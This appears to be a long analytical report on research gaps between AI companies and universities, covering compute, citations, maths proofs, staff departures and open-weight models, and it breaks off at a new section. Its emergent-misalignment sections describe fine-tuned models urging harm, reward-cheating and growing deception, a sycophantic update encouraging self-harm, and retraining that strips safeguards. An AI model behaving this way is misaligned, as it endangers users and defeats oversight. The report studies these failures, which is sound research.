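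Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division appear to rely mainly on their parent companies' chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A university could rent chips too, so its main obstacle is money. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

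Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a powerful type of GPU, at the end of 2025. Its estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are about 1.6 million and 1.2 million, and all three have wide margins of error. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers. Even if 5,000 researchers had shared the other half equally, each would have had about 170 H100s, more than forty times as many chips as the typical academic has.

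### What a small budget can buy

Academics with four GPUs can still train a model, but only a small one. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured how long academics would need to reproduce existing models on the equipment they had. Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With more efficient settings, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of 192. The largest models whose size is public have around a trillion weights, about a thousand times as many.

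The difference in size matters more for some questions than for others. A researcher can test a faster training method on a small model, and company engineers can then check whether it still works on a large one. But nobody can use a billion-weight model to find out whether a frontier model hides its abilities from testers, because the small model may not have those abilities.

More computing power seems to help a paper get noticed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Computing power correlated with citations, but not strongly with whether the authors worked at a university or a company. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after studying papers from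 leading language-processing conferences. The correlation with citations may also arise because successful researchers find it easier to get computing power.

### Papers and citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the research published by five companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from the open database OpenAlex but also from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic.

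Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by this rule:

credit to an institution = its authors on the paper ÷ all authors on the paper.

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets half a paper and 50 citations. An author with several employers counts for only one of them. After this adjustment, the results were:

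| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind (including Google) | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **Five companies** | **78** | **1,527** | **119,845** |
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
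| UC Berkeley | 23 | 421 | 9,705 |
| MIT | 20 | 607 | 12,276 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
| **Six universities** | **22** | **3,578** | **78,858** |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind alone received more than half of the corporate citations. OpenAI's 64 papers drew almost as many citations as Stanford's 828. The companies' advantage remained when Strauss and colleagues allowed for topic, although it was largest in research on aligning and testing models.

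The totals are inexact. An OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data, and including it would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's website. Both gaps make the companies look weaker than they were. The fractional method gives every author equal weight, so a company manager who arranged access to computers gets as much credit as the student who ran the experiments.

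Citations measure how much other researchers use or mention a paper. A scientist who tests a company's model will usually cite the paper that introduced it, even if that paper explains little about how the model works. OpenAI and Anthropic can also choose to publish only their most important results, which raises their average citations per paper. But citations don't reflect what the companies have learned and not published. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024. This doesn't show that its scientists knew less in 2024, since the company may have been withholding research from competitors.

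Stanford HAI's figures on AI research worldwide seem to contradict this picture. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%. Only six of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers came from companies alone, down from 19 in 2022. This is partly because Stanford HAI covers all of AI, including computer vision, and universities in every country. It counts joint papers separately, and Google contributed to seven of the top 100. It also relies on OpenAlex, in which Strauss and colleagues found no papers by Anthropic.

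Much of the influence may come from joint work between universities and companies. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) examined about 9,000 papers with accompanying code. Purely academic teams wrote most of them, but papers by mixed teams of academics and company researchers were cited more, and others used their code more. The mixed teams also tended to choose questions similar to industry's. Academics who want to influence frontier research can do so by collaborating with companies, but they give up some freedom to set the agenda.

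### University methods in company models

Strauss and colleagues add that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine. One of their examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the transformer's designers worked at Google, but its central mechanism, attention, which lets a model weigh the relevance of different words, came from a 2014 paper by three university researchers, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. In three later cases, ideas also moved in both directions between universities and companies.

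FlashAttention is a faster way of computing attention. Attention compares every word in a text with every other word, and an ordinary program writes the whole table of results to the GPU's main memory, which is slow. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo found a way to do the calculation in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the full table is never stored. The answer is the same, and the memory required grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. Google researchers had already shown that the memory could be saved, but Dao's team also made the calculation much faster. PyTorch, the programming library that Meta created, has included the method since 2023.

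Direct preference optimisation came from Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford in 2023. It simplified a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model then learns to please the second one. The Stanford team showed mathematically that the second model is unnecessary. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then

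σ( β log[π(A) ÷ π₀(A)] − β log[π(B) ÷ π₀(B)] ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and β controls how far the model may move from the original. Training adjusts the weights to make this chance as high as possible for the choices that people really made. If β is 1, and the model has become twice as likely to give A and half as likely to give B, the formula yields 80%. Meta used the method to train its Llama 3 models in 2024.

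In 2023, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench, a test of how well models fix software. They collected 2,294 real problems from public software projects, asked models to fix them, and ran each project's own tests to check the repairs. The best model at the time solved about 2%. In 2024, OpenAI worked with Jimenez and his colleagues to select 500 problems that human programmers had checked, and frontier developers then advertised their scores on that version.

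All three ideas were cheap to try on a small scale, and anyone could check that they worked. They are well-known successes, so we can't tell from them how many university ideas companies ignore. But they show that academics without frontier models have contributed to how companies build and measure them.

### Checking companies' results in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of academic expertise because its leading experts mostly work at universities, yet AI companies have recently produced major results in it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity, meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite within a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

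OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The checker can confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists three checks that remained for outsiders: running the code on a clean system, inspecting the axioms and libraries it uses, and comparing its statements with the official wording of the prize problem. By 20 September nobody outside OpenAI had announced completing all three. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) similarly recommends that physicists check whether the formal statement of a machine proof matches the physical claim, and work through enough of the key steps to understand the argument.

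Outsiders also have to establish who deserves credit. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the problem and had verified a related result in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI's proof followed their approach, while Alpöge thought it looked closer to another proof of theirs. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, gave the main credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for earlier work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) pointed out that the dispute may make researchers wonder whether it is safe to use a company's tools on their unpublished discoveries.

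A similar question arose over OpenAI's proof, released in October, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts reviewed the proof and accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, an omission that only people who knew that literature well could have noticed.

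Papers without a complete formal proof need more basic checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a reviewing system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI, all missed by the company's internal review. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived correction. In another case, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a faulty proof. Three reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. OSVerify's checks were independent of OpenAI's review process, but the system runs on frontier models, which only a few companies can build.

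Some mathematicians object to the companies' aims as well as their conduct. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, since a solution is only a proxy for understanding. Tao had earlier compared such problems to lighthouses that attract the efforts of human scientists, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The medallists know better than any AI company how mathematicians develop new ideas. But they also have an interest in preserving the kind of work that made them famous, and people who need the answer to a problem may care less about how it was found.

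Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier, and propose this kind of judging as universities' main future role. Mathematics suits their proposal best, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. An outsider checking a company's claim that a model is safe usually needs the model, and often the company's records too. Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that universities find it increasingly difficult to examine or reproduce the systems that research depends on.

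### Professors and students who leave

Universities also need people who can judge such work, and companies are hiring many of them. Academics began leaving well before ChatGPT. A study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, summarised in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, counted 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 to take jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups.

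The broadest evidence comes from *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a Becker Friedman Institute study that linked publications to US Census Bureau records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry was already 48% in 2001 and reached 68% by 2019. After inflation, the earnings of the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while those of the best-paid academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed several times as many patents.

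New researchers have also shifted toward companies. In 2011, new AI PhDs went to companies and universities in almost equal numbers, but by 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to universities, according to Stanford HAI figures cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

Professors seem to have left for AI companies at a faster rate in 2026. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, by the Chinese journalist 张, summarised a report by The Information that named several who had left that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a healthier cycle in which professors spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. But he expected most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay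 there, because the companies' powerful equipment is hard to give up.

The companies now recruit well beyond computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal in July and announced within minutes that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economics professors since May to study AI's effects on jobs. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports similar concerns at Stanford's business school.

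Chandar and Frazier wrote *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) after colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas had left for AI companies. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower", and fear that society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build. Researchers who move keep their knowledge, can study models that no university has, and may make the company's own research more careful. But the public loses the benefit of their independence and freedom to publish. For instance, a professor who joins a model provider can no longer serve on the EU's scientific panel.

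These moves also make it harder to treat company researchers and academics as two separate kinds of expert. Scientists who change employers keep their understanding of AI, though their access and interests change.

### Public computing schemes

Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* advises universities against trying to match the companies' pay. Governments can help with access to computing, which Gonzalez and others give as a main reason researchers leave universities. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot scheme to give researchers and teachers that access. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years. An older programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions.

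The benefits have gone mainly to universities that were already strong. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Applying for a large allocation takes staff and experience that smaller institutions often lack. Research funding has also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation (NSF) accepted 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%.

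Both schemes are changing. The award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the NSF granted $35 million for a centre that will run a permanent version of the national AI resource. The grant pays to set up the centre and isn't a measure of how much computing power researchers will eventually receive, but it is small next to company spending. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which works out to $35 million about every six hours. Public schemes can give many more academics the means to test ideas like FlashAttention, but they would have to grow several hundredfold before a university could train its own frontier model.

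## What can outside researchers learn from open-weight models?

A university that cannot train a frontier model can still download a model that is only some months behind the frontier. Its researchers can then look for the internal computations behind the model's behaviour and test whether its safeguards survive tampering. They have a harder time judging how far their results apply to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, because downloadable models are weaker and the companies that release them seldom disclose the training data.

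### Levels of access

Outsiders can have four levels of access to a model. In the table, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Questions it can answer | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a closed model | Send requests and read the answers | How often does the model make mistakes, refuse requests or give harmful advice? | Why it does so, and whether the developer has changed it since |
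| Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer | Upload examples and question the retrained copy | How does a particular kind of training change the model's behaviour? | What changed inside the model |
| Holding the weights | Record and alter the internal computations, retrain the model freely, pass on an identical copy | Which computations cause a behaviour? Can someone strip out the safeguards? | Where the model learned the behaviour |
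| Holding the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions | Search the data, follow an ability through training, retrain with some of the data left out | Which texts taught the model an ability, and when did it appear? | Whether a much larger model would learn in the same way |

Outsiders are losing access to fine-tuning for OpenAI's models. The company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will refuse new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027, according to *Deprecations*, its page on services being withdrawn. Tessl, a software company, noted that Google and Anthropic still let business customers fine-tune some models through cloud services.

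Developers also shut down closed models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments on them. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first version of GPT-4o, which many published experiments had used.

### How weights permit interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save and change these numbers. A typical experiment has four steps.

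1. **Record the activations.** The researchers give the model a set of prompts and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Call the list for one token *h*.

2. **Find a direction or a feature.** The simplest way is to average *h* over the model's harmful answers, average it again over its harmless ones, and subtract. The difference is a direction, and moving *h* along it may make harmful answers more likely. A finer method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite *h* as a sum of a few parts:

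   h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

   Each *d* is a fixed direction, known as a feature, and each *a* measures how active that feature is. An autoencoder may have more than 100,000 features, but for any one token almost all the *a*'s are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is most active. To compare a misbehaving model with a well-behaved one, they calculate

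   shift of feature i = average aᵢ in the misbehaving model − average aᵢ in the well-behaved model.

3. **Change it.** The researchers add a multiple of the feature to the activations while the model is running, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*d*ᵢ. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. This is called steering.

4. **See whether the behaviour changes.** The steered model answers a set of test questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the originals. They also check that the answers still make sense, because a large α can turn them into nonsense.

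Without steering, researchers would know only that a feature and a behaviour occur together. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared well-behaved and misbehaving versions of four open-weight models. Among the features that had shifted most, they picked out about 30 in each model that seemed relevant to harmful or safe behaviour. Steering showed that only 20% of these could make a well-behaved model misbehave, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict whether it would.

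### Emergent misalignment

Vetter and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment, an effect that outsiders had discovered the year before. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing flawed code, makes it misaligned on unrelated subjects. A model is misaligned if, for example, its answers express an intention to harm people or encourage them to break the law.

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, none of whom worked at OpenAI, reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service. The training data paired each of 6,000 requests for programming help with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The retrained model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on everyday problems. About 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The misalignment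 vanished when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on the answers looking like an attempt to harm an unsuspecting user.

Fine-tuning access was enough to make this discovery in GPT-4o, but not to explain it. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied the problem in small open-weight models, whose internal workings they could examine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a very simple change to just one of a model's many tables of weights could produce it. One model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.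 In a companion study, the same group used the subtraction method to find a single direction behind the behaviour. Adding it made a normal model misaligned, and removing it improved many misaligned models.

Because the models were small, other groups could check the effect without much compute. One co-author, Neel Nanda, led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so the work was not done entirely by outsiders.

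### OpenAI's study of its own model

In a study published in June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. Training on wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

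To find the cause, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's original training data. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the misaligned copies, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in passages where morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained copies.

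Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice then makes the malicious characters more prominent, because they would be likely to give such advice. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour gets worse on unrelated subjects too.

The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. A copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on that test, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model. Further tests showed the copy had become more deceptive. Emergent misalignment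 was easy to undo. After 35 training steps on secure code, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%.

Outsiders could not have carried out this study because it required GPT-4o's weights and some of its training data. The team also had versions of OpenAI's models without safety training. They used these to show that emergent misalignment also arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

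The OpenAI team acknowledged that their case was favourable. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a simple test could detect it, and they compared models before and after brief training. Finding a problem that nobody has noticed, after months of training on many tasks, would be much harder.

### Checking the result on open models

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues at the University of Bonn reported applying OpenAI's method to versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 with between 7 and 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned comparison copies on good answers about the same subjects. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned responses 17% to 35% of the time, while the comparison copies almost never did.

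Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature inside a model, also changed behavior. One feature in Gemma 3 was most active when users tried to talk the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Strengthening it in a well-behaved copy made 62% of the answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. Weakening a feature in a misaligned model could cut the share of misaligned answers to about 1%.

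The academic group in Bonn found much the same mechanism as OpenAI in models from three other companies. This is independent support, since the group had no stake in OpenAI's result. But the group still needed closed models, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the training answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to grade the results. If both models misjudge what counts as harmful in the same way, the study's results will reflect that error.

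Vetter and colleagues also asked where the harmful features come from. They searched a million web documents for passages that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4o, where training on answers written by people produced less than 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. Misalignment therefore seems to depend on the form of the examples, or on whether an AI model wrote them, as well as on their subject.

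Meta, Alibaba and Google have not published the data they trained these models on, so the Bonn group took its million documents from an open collection as a stand-in. The group can therefore show what kind of text activates a feature, but not which texts created it.

### Training models from scratch: *Deep Ignorance*

All these experiments altered models that somebody else had already trained. Finding out how a model would behave if it had never seen certain texts requires training one from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to address a problem specific to open-weight models. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone who has them can undo the refusals with a little more training. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute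 and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether a model that had never learned the dangerous knowledge would be safer.

The team chose to filter knowledge related to biological threats out of the training data. The filter first searched every document for a list of specialist terms, and over 90% of documents passed without further checks. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. The milder version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team then trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and differed mainly in their data and safeguards.

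They measured the result with existing multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

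The filtered models did far worse on the subject than the unfiltered one but equally well on other subjects. They also resisted training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards for open-weight models had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model could still use the relevant information when it was in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried withstood every combination of attacks.

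Nobody could have answered this question with a downloaded model, because its developer has already chosen the training data. The experiment also took a lot of computing power by academic standards. Running the filter alone took a day and a half on 80 H100s. But the experiment was tiny next to a frontier project. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, training each model took about 2 × 10²² calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly 3,000 times as many, though it calls this estimate speculative.

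Frontier developers have tried filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned it publicly, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they checked the outcome. Company researchers may well know more about the technique than the *Deep Ignorance* team.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for narrow scientific topics. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much more thorough filtering.

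### Shared tools and fully open models

Few academics can afford to train sparse autoencoders for every model they want to study, so they often use ready-made ones. Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, has given away some of the best tools for independent research on open models. It published a collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, and Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, in 2025. Vetter and colleagues used both, along with autoencoders that two other researchers had trained for Llama and Qwen.

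This dependence slows the research. The newest model in the Bonn study, Gemma 3, was 17 months old when the results appeared, because academics tend to study models for which tools already exist. But OpenAI's researchers were only a little quicker, publishing their findings about GPT-4o when it was 13 months old.

The best-known fully open models are Pythia, from EleutherAI, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion weights. If the Bonn group had used Olmo, they could have searched the documents the model actually learned from. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models together with the data, so other researchers can study how removing documents affected the model's internal workings. But fully open models are smaller and less capable than the best open-weight ones.

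### How far behind the frontier are open models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months. The gap in scores has averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The table gives scores for some well-known models up to spring 2026.

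| Model | Developer | Released | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Closed | 159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | Closed | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | Closed | 156 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | April 2026 | Open weights | 152 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 150 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai (China) | February 2026 | Open weights | 147 |
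| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | Open weights | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open weights | 141 |

These scores have wide margins of error. The range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5.

The lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Public questions can end up in training data, so the longer figure is probably the better guide to general ability. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated the lag at less than a year. None of these estimates covers unreleased models.

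Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A company that only publishes weights sees little of what people do with them, and outside researchers see even less. If this training creates new faults, there may be no open-weight model in which outside researchers can study them.

A lag of several months matters little for research on failures that weaker models share. Emergent misalignment appeared in tiny models and in GPT-4o, and a similar feature caused it in OpenAI's and Google's models. But its frequency varied between models. In the Bonn study, the same medical examples made 21% of one model's answers misaligned and 35% of another's. Open-weight research can therefore show that a kind of failure exists and suggest where to look for the cause, but someone still has to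 measure how often it happens in a given closed model.

### Size and supply

The best open-weight models have also become too big for most academics to use. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. That is about 100 times as many as the largest model in the Bonn study. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Just storing them takes 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running or fine-tuning the model takes more memory.

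Researchers who study open weights also depend on companies to keep releasing them. Companies made all four models in the Bonn study, and Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data. A company can change its policy at any time. Meta's Llama models were among the most popular for academic work, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although earlier Qwen models had open weights.

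### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Governments could also cut off the supply of open-weight models, which looked possible in the United States in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, The Next Web reported.

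The open-weights letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, responded to this threat. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

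The signed text reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. The signatories also ask for more computing power for researchers. They admit that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. On safety, they say that outsiders can find flaws and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

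The letter cites no research, but some of its signatories, including EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire, do research of this kind. The history of emergent misalignment partly supports their argument about finding flaws, since outsiders discovered the problem, located a cause in open models and later confirmed OpenAI's explanation. But discovering the problem in GPT-4o required only a fine-tuning service, which a company can offer without publishing weights. OpenAI signed the letter two months after it began closing that service.

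Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attack might be quick to prepare while the defence took years. He asked for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial grievance, given the accusation against Moonshot, but added that this does not make its case on safety wrong.

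Researchers on both sides accept the facts behind the objection about misuse. Casper and colleagues, who also value open weights for research, explain that a user can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model and remove the model's own safeguards by retraining it. The developer cannot see who is using the model or take it back. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

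Some of the harm from open-weight models has already happened. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* included a report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

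The size of the newest models offers some protection against misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that mostly well-resourced groups will be able to misuse the largest models, because running and retraining them takes so much hardware and skill. Several contributors work for Z.ai, which has an interest in this conclusion because it makes the GLM models. The protection will be temporary if smaller models keep improving.

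Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models add to the risk. A fair test of an open-weight model has to cover both the version the developer releases and versions that someone has deliberately retrained to cause harm. The *Deep Ignorance* team and others who study tampering specialize in this, and their evidence so far gives the letter's signatories little reason to trust the safeguards now in use. But tests on a model cannot show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, because that also depends on how quickly hospitals install security updates and how long a new vaccine takes to reach people. Neither company researchers nor open-weight researchers are experts in those things.

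## Is knowledge of AI's social harms held mainly outside the companies?

Scholars of ethics and society base their claim to expertise on their knowledge of the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, courts and workplaces. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Troubling translation* that nobody can judge an AI system's risks without looking at the culture, economy and institutions around it.

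Much of the evidence for this claim comes from systems older and simpler than today's frontier models. The claim is harder to apply to chatbots because the companies that run them hold the records of how people use them.

### Five traps

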